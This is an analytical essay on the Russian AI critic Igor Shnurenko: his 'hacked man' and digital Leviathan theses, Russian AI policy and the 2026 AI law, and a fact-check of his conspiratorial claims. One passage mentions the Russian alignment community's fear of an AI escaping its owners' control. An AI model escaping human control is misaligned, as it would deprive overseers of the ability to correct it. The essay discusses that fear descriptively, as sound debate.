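# Igor Shnurenko in the Russian debate on AI: his position, his critics and his Western counterparts

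## Who Igor Shnurenko is and what he argues about AI

Igor Anatolievich Shnurenko is a Russian writer, lecturer and critic of digitalization, the move of public services, schooling, work and commerce onto digital platforms. Since 2020 he has written several books and one long philosophical article on artificial intelligence (AI) and the people who promote it. He mainly argues that AI lets its owners take control of human minds, and that this is already happening through today's phones, feeds and algorithms. He thinks strong AI, a machine with general intelligence like a human's, is impossible in principle, so his warning does not depend on anyone building it.

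### Life and publications

*“Dark Ontology” in the Historical Context of the “Denial of Consciousness”* (2020) lists Shnurenko, its author, as a lecturer at the TechnoScience library, part of the public library system of north-western Moscow, and an expert of the Russian International Affairs Council. Most of the other biographical detail comes from his Bulgarian publisher, Iztok-Zapad. Its author page, *Igor Shnurenko*, describes him as a screenwriter and founder of high-tech media who has taken part in conferences at the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Higher School of Economics. According to the same page, he also wrote many English-language pieces on cybernetics and the digital economy as Cyril Gilson. The page gives no titles or outlets for these pieces, so the publisher's claim is the only evidence for the pseudonym so far.

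The page is also promotional. Iztok-Zapad calls him "a globally influential lecturer" and credits the 2020 article with starting a broad debate, yet the article's PhilArchive entry lists no works that cite it. A philosophy index could easily miss a debate held in Russian lecture halls, but the publisher gives no example of one.

Shnurenko runs a Telegram channel and a YouTube channel called AntiTuring. AntiTuring is also a section title in his first book on AI, *The Demon Within*, and refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Shnurenko wrote the book before COVID-19 and dated the preface September 2020. The Russian edition came out in 2021 and the Bulgarian edition in 2022. Much of the book is about the tantalum, lithium, server halls and badly paid data workers that the industry depends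 on. In the preface, he describes AI as a different thing for each person along the supply chain: a talking cylinder in the corner for a housewife in Texas, racks to cool for a Chinese engineer, and a narrow mine shaft for a Congolese boy.

During the quarantine of 2020 he wrote a sequel on what such systems do to society and human nature. Its Bulgarian edition, *The Hacked Man. Homo fractus*, came out on 23 March 2023, and *To Kill Leviathan* followed on 15 February 2024. The publisher also lists *The God Killer*, about transhumanism (the project of remaking humans through technology), and a dystopian novel, *The Tower Manager*.

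His newest book, *Epstein Archipelago* (2026), went on sale in Bulgaria on 30 March. It is about Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and sex offender, and treats AI as part of the system of power around men like him. In the introduction, Shnurenko describes closed territories where the owners have suspended law and ordinary morality, and he warns that what they try out there may spread over the whole planet. In his notes, the translator, Rayko Popov, defines the "digital Leviathan" as a conglomerate of machines, mostly AI systems, together with the people who service them and hybrids of the two. He defines the "swarm" as a merged consciousness that controls its members through algorithms.

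Shnurenko's view of what AI does to people has apparently not changed. The Leviathan and the swarm both appear in the 2020 preface, where the swarm mind replaces the personality that the "hacked man" has lost. He has become more specific about who is to blame, however. In 2020 he described the Leviathan as a new formation with features of a state, while in 2026 he writes of two new kinds of being, masters and slaves, and names one of the masters. This changes his emphasis more than his doctrine, since his 2020 article already blamed "technocratic elites". He does not discuss the large language models that have spread since 2022 in the introduction to the new book, so there is no sign there that they have changed his mind.

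### From estrangement to the digital Leviathan

In an interview of 16 March 2022, Shnurenko laid out the argument as a chain that starts before any machine is involved, when people become estranged from themselves and lose touch with their own minds. His 2020 preface describes how a person loses the will to act. Shnurenko writes that people are first separated from one another until they no longer have a motive to talk, and are then kept from taking an interest in anything important. The "attention economy" keeps them from such interests by buying and selling them while they consume "content", a state in which they give no thought to their own future, their families or society.

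Devices and social networks exploit this condition. They measure pulse, joy, apathy and anger, and an estranged person gives up this data without much resistance. According to the publisher's summary of *The Hacked Man*, people become "predictable elements of a global network" as a result.

Shnurenko next describes what he calls the synthetic unconscious. The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung held that all people share a collective unconscious, an inherited layer of images and patterns that shapes dreams, myths and religion. Shnurenko thinks that social networks, devices and virtual worlds are now producing a machine-made substitute for it, a privately owned stock of images that people still share and draw on unconsciously.

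The last link is the digital Leviathan, a global system of platforms and algorithms with state-like power. The name recalls Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher whose *Leviathan* describes people giving up their freedom to a sovereign in return for safety. In Shnurenko's version, people give it up because they no longer want to make decisions. He calls such a person a hacked man, someone so estranged from his own mind that algorithms can steer him and he welcomes it.

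Some of the links are easier to check than others. Saying that platforms measure their users and sell their attention simply describes their business. Experiments would have to show how far this measuring lets anyone steer behaviour. The synthetic unconscious is harder to pin down. The term does refer to something, since millions of people now take their images of the world from the same few feeds. But to call this an *unconscious* is to claim that it works beneath awareness and as a single whole, and it is not obvious what observation would count against that.

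Because estrangement comes first in Shnurenko's chain, the machine exploits a human weakness rather than creating it, which leaves room for people to recover. He insists in the preface that the future is open, and that those who announce the rule of machines want this to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He even writes there of using AI to raise people's creative and cognitive abilities.

In the interview, Shnurenko counts the developers among the hacked. His earlier texts suggest that this is because they have accepted the same picture of themselves that their products impose on users. In the preface, he complains that programmers dismiss as mysticism whatever mathematics does not explain, including human consciousness and free will. Yet after decades of study, he says, they still cannot predict what a roundworm with 800 neurons will do in the next second. (The worm usually studied in laboratories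 has 302, which strengthens his point.) In the 2020 article, he adds a political version of the argument, that an elite that tries to calculate and control the future loses its own freedom as well, because its members must then follow the plan, and any who resist become apostates.

He also says that officials are wrong to reduce the danger to computer security. His objection fits the chain described above. Security protects a system against intruders, but the chain doesn't require one, so even a phone with perfect encryption that works exactly as its maker intended can estrange its owner.

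### The case against "denying consciousness"

Shnurenko lays the philosophical groundwork in the 2020 article, where he argues against philosophies that treat direct conscious experience as an illusion. He calls this view the denial of consciousness, a label he takes from the British philosopher Galen Strawson, whose list of deniers includes Paul Feyerabend, Richard Rorty, Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland. Shnurenko adds Levi Bryant, an American philosopher who in 2013 posted a set of short theses online as "axioms for a dark ontology". Bryant claims in them that being has no plan, everything has a physical substrate, there is no magic, and humans are one kind of animal among others and not the summit of existence.

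Shnurenko first argues that experience gives knowledge that physical description leaves out. He retells the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. The question is whether she learns something new when she first sees a red tomato. Shnurenko prefers the physicist Arthur Eddington's version, which is about what a man with no sense of humour can know about jokes.

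Shnurenko next accuses the deniers of contradicting themselves. If experience is an illusion, as they hold, then he argues that their sense of it as an illusion is an illusion too. He compares them to Epimenides, the Cretan who declared that all Cretans are liars. He also mocks Dennett for setting up a "science of consciousness" without explaining why anyone needs a science of something he considers illusory.

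Shnurenko's argument depends on the unstated premise that an illusion is itself an experience, so that being fooled already involves being conscious. Illusionists reject this intuitive premise. Melnikov (2026) explains their position in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, a survey of the dispute that does not discuss Shnurenko. Illusionists deny *phenomenal* consciousness, the private "what it is like" of pain or of seeing red, understood as a special property. They do not deny that people have subjective experience in a broader sense, or that they take in information, reason about it and report on it. On this view, the illusion is a mistaken belief that the brain forms about its own states, much as a magician's audience mistakenly believes that an assistant has been sawn in half.

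Melnikov reconstructs the reasoning behind this roughly as follows. Everything we believe about phenomenal consciousness comes from introspection. Introspection represents our inner states, so it can misrepresent them, and we have no independent way to check it. Phenomenal properties, taken at face value, are the single glaring anomaly in an otherwise successful physical picture of the world, and the anomaly disappears if we suppose that introspection distorts our inner states. So for a consistent naturalist, illusionism is the best explanation.

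The illusionist's position does not refute itself, because the illusionist reaches it by inference and still accepts inference. The jibe at Dennett can be answered too. If phenomenal consciousness is an illusion, science can still study why the illusion is so persistent and so universal.

Realists about consciousness have better objections than the liar paradox. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers argues that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody would if illusionism were true, and that illusionism is therefore false. Illusionists reply that this assumes we have direct access to our own minds, which they dispute. A second objection seems stronger, namely that introspection should not be treated more harshly than sense perception. Perception is also indirect, fallible and impossible to check except by more perception, yet few people conclude that tables are illusions. Melnikov points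 out that if the illusion of consciousness is unlike any other, illusionists have replaced one unique mystery with another and can hardly claim to have a simpler theory. He still does not think these objections settle the matter, because the two sides start from different ideas of what a theory of consciousness is for. Shnurenko may therefore be right that consciousness is real in the full sense, but he has not shown that denying it is incoherent.

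Shnurenko also defines the defenders of the denial too broadly. He includes physicalists, behaviourists, illusionists and some functionalists, and concedes that hardly any of the philosophers on the list would accept the name. But many physicalists think that consciousness is both real and physical, a position that the illusionist Keith Frankish classes as conservative realism. Bryant's theses, as Shnurenko quotes them, fit that position well enough. For example, a conservative realist would agree with the thesis that human cognitive abilities have biological roots.

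Shnurenko has two further complaints about Bryant in particular. The first is that Bryant rejects metaphysics but keeps one very metaphysical idea, that a conscious mind can posit a world without consciousness. The second is that Bryant moralizes. In one thesis, Bryant blames the worst abuses in history on people who believed they were serving a historical goal or an afterlife, and Shnurenko asks where such a judgement could come from in a universe of chance. The first complaint has some force against anyone who claims to do without metaphysics altogether. The second is weaker, since a universe with no purpose of its own can still contain creatures who have purposes and judge one another by them.

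### From philosophy to engineering

Shnurenko believes that engineers who see people as computers build systems that treat them as computers. In the article, he writes that technocrats equate free will with freedom of choice. Since a robot already chooses between algorithms, they credit it with about as much free will as a person has. This also puts people on the same level as robots, and the robot then looks like the better product, because it pursues a definite goal while a human being has moods. Shnurenko draws here on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who saw a mood as a relation to the world as a whole. No algorithm can calculate such a relation, he argues, so no one can control it, and a designer who wants control will treat it as a defect. On this reading, Bryant's philosophy supplies technocrats with a claim they want, that the thing they would like to ignore never existed.

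This account describes a plausible temptation but gives little evidence of what happened. Shnurenko cites *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* by Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, and mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as prophets of rule by a "supermind". He claims that researchers in machine learning and neuroscience took notice of Bryant's theses, but he doesn't name any of these researchers or any system designed under the influence of the theses.

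Another, simpler explanation is that an advertising company profits from predicting clicks, so it will model its users as predictable whether its engineers follow Dennett or Descartes. *The Demon Within* itself has a section called "The user as a resource". If profit is enough to explain the design, the philosophy is mostly a justification after the fact, and refuting it would not change the software.

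### His remedies

In the interview, Shnurenko supports European data protection as a first step. This fits the second link of his chain, since a platform that isn't allowed to collect a person's moods and habits has less to exploit. On his own premises, it can only be a first step, because data protection law relies heavily on consent, and the hacked man clicks "accept" to avoid thinking about it.

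The second remedy is decentralized networks, in which no single company or state holds the data and sets the rules for everyone. These would directly address the Leviathan's concentration of power but would do less about estrangement, because people can become just as estranged in a network that nobody owns.

Shnurenko wants the worst technologies banned outright, as human cloning was. Of the three remedies, this one requires the least of users, which matters a lot if they no longer want to make decisions. The cloning ban is also evidence against the claim that technology cannot be stopped, since governments forbade cloning people while the technique was still new. But cloning was easy to ban because it is one definite act, it requires a laboratory, and hardly any industry depended on it. Legislators could perhaps define a brain implant or a face-reading camera as precisely. However, a court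 could not recognize "estranging people from themselves" as an act, and the feeds that Shnurenko blames for it already have billions of willing users.

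## Where he stands among Russian officials, technologists and critics

By the time Shnurenko finished his first book on AI, the Russian government had decided to spread the technology as widely as it could. Officials have since admitted that AI can shape what people think, but they treat this as a reason to build more of it in Russia.

### The official position

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy by decree in October 2019. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), an English translation from the American research centre CSET, summarises the strategy as a set of goals for 2024 and 2030 meant to make Russia a leading AI power. The strategy defines AI as technology that *imitates* human cognitive functions and, on particular tasks, does at least about as well as people. Shnurenko could accept that definition, since he objects to mistaking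 the imitation for the real thing. The strategy also warns that strong AI, if anyone managed to build it, could do harm as well as good. The government was more worried about this than Shnurenko, who thinks such a machine is impossible.

Putin revised the strategy in February 2024. *Collective Intelligence*, a short summary of a Forbes article published by the company i-Free Group, lists more funding, new targets for adoption across industries and a new focus on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound. Another new target is to raise the level of trust in AI from 55% in 2022 to at least 80% by 2030. A government can make AI more reliable and hope that trust follows, or it can try to raise trust directly. The second approach would come close to what Shnurenko fears, a population that welcomes being steered, but we can't tell from the target alone which approach officials have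 in mind.

In October 2021, companies and research institutions including Sberbank and Yandex signed a voluntary code of AI ethics. The signatories accept that a human being is always responsible for what an AI system does. They also promise to tell people they are dealing with AI when it affects their rights. The code carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks these promises.

A binding law came only in 2026. In February, Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026) reported that the government wanted "flexible" rules that would spare commerce for now and concentrate on health care, education, the courts and public safety, where it thought errors most dangerous. The draft that appeared on 18 March was much broader. *The Law on AI in Russia* (2026), by the law firm BGP Litigation, says it covered the whole cycle of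 developing, introducing and using AI. A presidential council on civil legislation criticized that version. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a short text on 8 July, which Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a framework that works mainly as an incentive to developers. Putin signed it later that month, and its main provisions have applied since September.

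*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) goes through the draft law's 13 articles. The main duties apply only to large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Among these models, the law creates two privileged classes. A Russian company must build every part of a *sovereign* model itself, while a *national* model may contain foreign components if they have an open licence. Both kinds must process queries and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country, and both must conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government still has to decide how to test whether a model conforms to these values.

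Foreign models remain legal, but from 1 March 2027 the government may name situations in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Many systems already running have a transition period until September 2032. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister in charge of the subject, explained the law's purpose by saying it was important "to give Russian AI its own color" (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026).

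*AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (www1.ru, 2026) reported that the law's drafters had dropped compulsory labelling of AI-made content and left copyright, training on protected data and responsibility for a neural network's output to later regulations. So the ethics code clearly states who is responsible, but the law, which courts could enforce, does not yet do so.

Putin added to the programme on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, a conference Sberbank has held every year since 2019. He proposed renewing the national strategy up to 2036 and adopting a national action plan, so that people and autonomous systems work together as harmoniously as possible. He wants management, industry, the economy and the social sphere rebuilt around this task (Anton Balakirev, 2026, *Putin Proposed Updating Russia's AI Strategy*). He said in the speech that AI should enter every sphere of life (quoted in Zvezda, 2026,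 *Putin Proposed Updating the National AI Strategy to 2036*).

In the same speech, Putin said something Shnurenko might have written, that a model that has learned alien values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and "forms their consciousness and value code", according to RIA Novosti (2026), in *Putin: An AI Model Imperceptibly Forms the Value Code of Millions*. He thus accepted that an AI can change people without their noticing, a premise most technologists would want to argue about. But Putin objected to the values being *alien* (the Russian word, *chuzhoy*, can mean both "foreign" and "not one's own"). A model with the right values would presumably influence its users just as imperceptibly, and he did not present that as a danger. Shnurenko thinks steering people in this way is harmful whoever does it.

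### Sberbank and German Gref

Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that now calls itself Sber, is involved in nearly all of this. It develops GigaChat, one of the leading Russian models, signed the ethics code, and hosts the conference at which the president announces policy. Three of its employees, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, have also published a scholarly analysis of how Russia regulates AI, *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025).

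Its head, German Gref, sounded reassuring through the autumn of 2026. In September he said that the future of AI lay in rationally complementing people, not replacing their minds, according to the business news agency Prime (2026) in *Gref Sees the Future of AI in Rationally Complementing People*. *Gref Declined to See Neural Networks as Unfathomable Magic* (Infox, 2026) reports that in November he said Sberbank does not regard AI as magic or an object of worship, and that its priority is an organization centred on people, which only AI makes it possible to build fully. By 4 December he was calling AI the main tool for raising productivity in a cooling economy, RBC (2026) reported in *Gref Named the Main Tool against a Cooling Economy*.

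Gref does admit that AI has limits. In Prime's *Gref on What Cannot Yet Be Entrusted to AI* (2026), he gives the example of rethinking the basis of a business model. But this limit concerns what AI can do well, and the word "yet" suggests that he expects it to change. He doesn't discuss in these remarks whether an AI that did its job perfectly could harm the person using it. Shnurenko's whole case rests on that possibility, so the two men are hardly arguing with each other.

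Shnurenko also attributes to Gref a remark about European data rules. He quotes it from memory, and none of Gref's statements above deals with data protection, so the remark remains unconfirmed. Even without it, Sberbank's interest in the matter is clear, because strict consent rules would be expensive for a bank that trains models on customer data.

### Three charges and the official answers

Shnurenko calls conferences on AI ethics theatre. Officials have not replied to him, but what happened to the 2026 law gives his view some support, because anyone who had watched only the conferences would have expected stricter rules. The companies that signed the code in 2021 promised to be open with people about the use of AI. Labelling what AI produces is a closely related duty, but in 2026 legislators made it optional. They also postponed liability.

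Unlike the ending of a play, however, the outcome wasn't fixed in advance. Between March and July, after the council's lawyers objected, the bill shrank from a law for the whole field to a law for large models. Argument appears to have influenced the change, though the timing may be a coincidence and the result favoured the developers. A voluntary code can also do some good inside a company, where an engineer can cite it when disagreeing with a manager. The best evidence against Shnurenko's view would be a product that a signatory withdrew or redesigned because of the code. Without such an example, the description "theatre" is unkind but not unreasonable.

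He also calls the planned digital schooling totalitarian. Officials say they see the danger too. The February plan put education among the high-risk fields. In November, Putin told young developers from Russia, Kazakhstan and India that taking ready answers from AI instead of learning for oneself was dangerous, according to Life.ru's *Putin and Tokayev Met Young AI Developers from Three Countries* (2026). He also said that teachers would matter more in the age of AI and that everyone would have to learn to work with it, according to headlines published alongside Vedomosti's *What Putin Said about AI Strategy, Sovereign Models and Bans* (2026).

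This answers a different worry. Putin is concerned about lazy pupils, whom a good teacher can help. Shnurenko's word "totalitarian" refers to a school that runs on a platform which records the child and decides what the child sees. Thotahewage and Tarasenko mention no special protection for schools in the law as passed, so the February promise seems to have lapsed or moved to later regulations. The law could also support Shnurenko's charge. If the government put schools on its list of places where only sovereign or national models are allowed, every AI tutor in the country would have to pass a state test of values. Nobody has announced this. The explanatory note mentions state information systems above all, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko say only that the list may be broader. "Totalitarian" is therefore too strong as a description of present Russian schools, but somewhat reasonable as a warning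 about a power that takes effect in March 2027.

The third charge is that Russia copies American platforms and is a digital colony. Officials largely agree, and their answer is for Russia to develop and control its own AI models. Putin said at the Valdai Club, where he regularly meets foreign experts, that most platforms using AI were foreign and that Russia had to develop its own, according to the AI news page of HSE, the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. Prime's *Russia Must Itself Control the Safety of Domestic AI Models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he said Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. He also warned against leaving others able to cut the country off from technology, and he proposed that smartphones offer their owners a choice of AI apps.

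How good an answer this is depends on what makes a country a colony. If the problem is that a foreign company can switch off the service or read the data, Russian data centres and models help. The "national" class still lets developers build on foreign components, although open ones are hard to take back once a developer has a copy. But Shnurenko's word "copies" suggests a different problem. Yandex's model is called YandexGPT, after an abbreviation that the American company OpenAI made famous, and a Russian feed that sells users' attention works on the same principle as an American one. On his account, the Russian feed would estrange its users just as much, so independence from American companies would only move the digital Leviathan to Russia.

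His own position also contains a tension. His "colony" complaint is about who owns the system, and the usual remedy for a colony is a national state with its own industry. But a strong national owner may estrange people more, which is the harm his estrangement argument describes. His proposal of decentralized networks avoids this problem, but it also separates him from most Russians who speak of digital colonialism.

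### Critics who share some of his premises

Like Shnurenko, the entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov thinks that digitalization puts citizens at the mercy of whoever holds their data. He has warned about a new class of officials and programmers with access to everybody's records. Ashmanov has spent decades in the software business, including a period at the search company Rambler, and sits on the presidential human rights council. He wrote a popular guide called *Digital Hygiene* with Natalya Kaspersky, who heads a data-security company.

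Ashmanov reaches this position by a different argument. He talks about databases, leaks and access rights, which an auditor could inspect, and he doesn't need a theory of consciousness. His remedy is digital sovereignty, which requires a capable state. He also co-founded Kribrum, a company that monitors social networks, so he knows the technology from the owner's side. Shnurenko's complaint that officials reduce the danger of AI to computer security would also apply to much of what Ashmanov says. But Ashmanov's concerns are easier to turn into law, and the law of 2026, with its rules about where servers are located and who owns them, is much closer to his concerns than to Shnurenko's.

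Vladimir Kutyrev, a philosopher from Nizhny Novgorod, is closer to Shnurenko in temper. In *The Natural and the Artificial* (1994) he described a conflict between the world people were born into and the one they are building, and argued that the second was crowding out the first. He later attacked transhumanism at length and defended the human being as a tradition worth keeping. Shnurenko shares his refusal to see people as an early version of something better. But in Kutyrev's account nobody directs the spread of the artificial world. Scientists and ordinary consumers push it along with the best intentions, whereas Shnurenko increasingly names people who profit from it and, he thinks, direct it. Kutyrev's view is bleaker because it leaves nobody to overthrow, but it also requires less proof, since he has to show only a tendency and Shnurenko has to show an intention as well.

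The historian Olga Chetverikova goes furthest in seeing deliberate intent behind digitalisation. Her books include *Digital Totalitarianism: How It Is Being Done in Russia* and *Transhumanism in Russian Education: Our Children as a Commodity*. She writes as an Orthodox Christian and sees school reform as part of a programme by a global elite hostile to Christianity. Her charge against digital schooling is nearly the same as Shnurenko's, but she bases it more on who she believes is behind the reforms than on how the software works.

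On religion, Shnurenko stands somewhere between her and the secular critics. He writes about demons and god-killers, but when he argues, as in his 2020 article, he draws on Jackson, Eddington and Heidegger, and a reader without religious faith can follow him. He is more suspicious of the state than Ashmanov is, but much weaker on technical matters, since *The Demon Within* deals more with the industry's supply chain than with its algorithms.

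A small Russian circle came to AI through the Western idea of *alignment*, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophes, translated work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on the subject, and volunteers run a Russian version of the discussion site LessWrong. People in this circle fear a machine that escapes its owners' control, while Shnurenko fears one that stays under it. Since he also holds that strong AI cannot exist, he would regard their central problem as a fantasy that serves the industry. They would reply that his argument gives no protection if he is wrong about what machines can do. The two sides could still agree on a good deal, for example that a company's assurances about its own product deserve little trust.

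### How far his influence reaches

There is little evidence that anyone in power listens to Shnurenko. Putin's sentence about the "value code" resembles Shnurenko's premise, but fear of foreign ideas is far older in Russian politics than his books, and Putin drew the opposite conclusion from it. The law that followed contains none of Shnurenko's remedies. If any critic's vocabulary has entered official speech, it is that of sovereignty, which Ashmanov and others were using independently.

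Shnurenko's best credential is the translation of his books. Iztok-Zapad has published at least four of them in Bulgarian. Publishers don't usually keep publishing an author who doesn't sell, so this is evidence of a loyal readership, though only in one small market and through one publisher. A Novosibirsk series interviewed him about AI alongside technologists and science communicators, including Fetisov, Pavlovsky and Paevsky, so its editors at least considered his views worth hearing next to theirs. The Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy body, also lists him as an expert, though this is better evidence of his standing as a commentator than of any effect on policy.

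There is almost no evidence that scholars have responded to his work. The 2020 article has no recorded citations, and there are no known published reviews or rebuttals of his books. He addresses the public through Telegram and YouTube channels, but their existence doesn't show how large his audience is or whether it includes any programmers or lawmakers.

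## The charges of alarmism and conspiracy thinking, tested

There are no known reviews of Shnurenko's books, replies to his 2020 article or critiques of his interview, so nobody appears to have accused him by name of alarmism or conspiracy thinking. Russian writers do make both charges against the kind of talk he takes part in, and his own texts contain enough specific claims to check.

### What Russian sceptics say about digital alarm

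Critics usually target the phrase "digital concentration camp", which opponents of digitalization use for a society controlled through cameras, databases and electronic passes. Golyshko (2023), an analyst at the company RusBITech, calls it a dubious concept in *Falsified Reality*, an article for a telecommunications journal. He is equally wary of people who enthuse about the freedom of information. But he also says that information technology has made it possible to influence citizens everywhere, and he takes his epigraph from the Strugatsky brothers' novel *Hard to Be a God*, in which a man who thought barbed wire would keep off wolves realizes that it will go round the mines to stop convicts escaping. So even a sceptic accepts that technology meant to protect people can end up being used to confine them.

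Ashkinazi (2025) objects to the fear of AI itself, which he calls "artiphobia". His title, *The Artificial Is Natural, or Against Artiphobia*, could serve as a reply to Kutyrev, who thinks the artificial world is crowding out the natural one. A phobia is a fear out of proportion to the danger, so the term amounts to a charge of alarmism, and like any such charge it can't be proved without first measuring the danger. Neither Golyshko nor Ashkinazi is writing about Shnurenko.

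Talk of a global digital dictatorship has become more respectable. *‘Computer-Hitler’ Makes a Bid for Power* (2026), an article on the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, reports that such talk used to come only from conspiracy theorists and that leading investigative journalists now write of a "digital gulag". Wider use doesn't make the phrase accurate, but a critic who wants to call Shnurenko a conspiracy theorist can no longer rely on his choice of words and has to look at what he claims.

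### BlackRock, Vanguard and the citation databases

Shnurenko says that BlackRock and Vanguard, the world's two largest asset managers, help steer science through Web of Science and Scopus. These databases list academic journals and count how often papers cite one another. Web of Science belongs to Clarivate, which listed its shares in New York in 2019. Scopus belongs to Elsevier, part of the British group RELX.

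The two asset managers do own shares in this business. In recent years BlackRock has held up to about a tenth of RELX, and Vanguard roughly half as much. Clarivate's largest holders have included the private equity firm Leonard Green and Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family. These holdings are public because stock exchange rules require large shareholders to disclose their stakes.

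Holding shares is very different from directing research, though. BlackRock and Vanguard mostly run index funds, which buy every company in a market index roughly in proportion to its size. A fund that tracks London's largest companies has to buy RELX even if its manager has no interest in Scopus. The managers can vote on directors and executive pay, but they don't choose journals. Clarivate's editors do that for Web of Science, using published criteria, and a board of outside academics and librarians advises Elsevier on Scopus. Shnurenko would need to show that a fund manager had got a journal added or removed, or had promoted or held back a field of research, but he gives no such example.

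Some economists raise a related but more respectable worry, that rival firms compete less hard when the same funds own shares in them. Other economists dispute this. Even if it is right, it would explain why university libraries pay so much for these databases, but would have no bearing on which ideas scientists pursue.

Shnurenko is nevertheless right that the databases steer science, because governments and universities reward researchers for publishing in the journals listed there. In Russia the government did this openly. In May 2012 Putin signed a decree that set a target of 2.44% for the Russian share of papers in Web of Science by 2015. Ministries and universities then turned the target into publication requirements, which the government suspended in March 2022, as Clarivate was leaving the country. So for ten years it was Russian officials who pushed Russian scientists towards an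 American index. Shnurenko attributes the effect to the wrong people, and on this point the charge of conspiracy thinking is fair.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Shnurenko also says that Facebook's experiments in emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one user to another, were a huge success. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the best-known one in 2014. For one week in January 2012, they altered the news feeds of some of the 689,003 users in the study. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Software counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

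The users' wording shifted in the direction the researchers expected, but only very slightly. People who saw fewer positive posts cut their own use of positive words by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and their use of negative words rose by 0.04 percentage points. The effect size for positive words was 0.02, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ). Psychologists conventionally call an effect small at 0.2, which is ten times as large. The researchers also measured words, which are only a rough guide to moods. Someone whose friends have stopped posting about their holidays may mention her own less often without feeling any worse.

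The researchers answered that tiny effects add up on a network of Facebook's size, which is a serious point. In a separate experiment during the 2010 American elections, Facebook showed some 60 million users a reminder to vote with the faces of friends who had already voted. Robert Bond and colleagues reported in 2012 that the reminder made these users about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote. They estimated that it added 340,000 votes, including those of friends influenced indirectly. Although the effect on any one person was trivial, that many votes could decide a close election.

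Neither result shows anything like Shnurenko's hacked man. Later work also points to limited effects. For three months around the American election of 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. The users spent much less time on the platform, but their political attitudes and level of polarization did not change measurably. Three months may be too short, and attitudes that took ten years to form may persist after the feed changes. Still, the result counts against the view that feeds can remake a mind.

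This passage exaggerates, but it is not a conspiracy theory, since Facebook's own researcher published the experiment in a scientific journal. "Huge success" does fit one aspect of the experiment, because the company altered what hundreds of thousands of people saw without specifically asking them, and there was no public row until the researchers announced it.

### "Regulating" the population

The most damaging passage is in the preface to *The Demon Within*. Shnurenko writes there that the "so-called" coronavirus pandemic proved that factories that had switched to unmanned technology would keep running even with the whole planet locked up at home. He adds that the brave new world does not need so many people, and that we can already see our numbers being regulated, gently for now.

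The premise about factories was wrong when he signed the preface in September 2020. China's industrial output in the first two months of that year was 13.5% lower than a year earlier. Euro-area output fell by about 17% in April alone. A few highly automated plants may have kept running, but manufacturing as a whole still depended heavily on people.

The claim about numbers is no better supported. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal years, but the world's population still grew by well over 100 million in those two years. Most of the dead were old, so the deaths barely reduced the number of working-age people, whom automation would supposedly make superfluous. Governments also spent enormous sums on keeping people alive and on paying them while they could not work, which is hard to reconcile with a plan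 to reduce the population.

Shnurenko doesn't say who is doing the regulating or how, which makes his claim hard to refute but also leaves it unsupported. The claim closely fits the definition of a conspiracy theory because it implies a hidden purpose behind a public event and gives no evidence of one.

His criticism of surveillance during the same months is better supported. The preface lists "social monitoring" among the technologies that Russia was quick to adopt. In the spring of 2020, Moscow's authorities made people with COVID-19 symptoms install an app of that name and take selfies at unpredictable times to prove they were at home. The city issued tens of thousands of fines, including some to people who were asleep or too ill to answer, and later cancelled some of the fines. Shnurenko could have used cases like this to make a strong complaint about the pandemic without alleging a population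 plot.

### His own disavowal of conspiracy theories

Shnurenko would reject the charge. In the same preface he asks, rhetorically, whether we can rely on myths, the propaganda of interested organizations or conspiracy theories when the questions are this important. He also mocks a certain Dr Petrov, who believes that AI came straight from the CIA, as cryptocurrency did before it. According to Petrov, AI is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of bitcoin, who is a CIA employee nicknamed Scarecrow. Petrov also believes that the elites rule through yoga, because nothing in the world happens without a secret agreement.

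That last clause parodies conspiracy thinking, so Shnurenko clearly knows what it looks like. But after Petrov and his fellow professors vanish into the air like the spirits in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, he adds that what they said is still worth thinking about. He may mean only that foolish people sometimes stumble on real questions, but the remark also allows a conspiratorial reading.

A few pages later he comes close to Petrov's way of reasoning himself. He grants that some English books analyse the situation in depth and are frank about many things. He says the system allows them mainly as a source of feedback, because its beneficiaries want to know where something might break. On this reasoning, both suppressed and published criticism would prove that the system is powerful, so no observation could count against the theory. The same reasoning would also apply to *The Demon Within*,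 which publishers in Moscow and Sofia brought out without trouble.

In much of the preface, Shnurenko makes a smaller slip of the same kind by inferring a purpose from an effect. Scandals and catastrophes in the news do leave people little time to think, but he writes that somebody creates this atmosphere *so that* they will not think. Newspapers and platforms have an obvious commercial reason to excite their readers, which explains the same facts without anyone wanting to keep the public from thinking.

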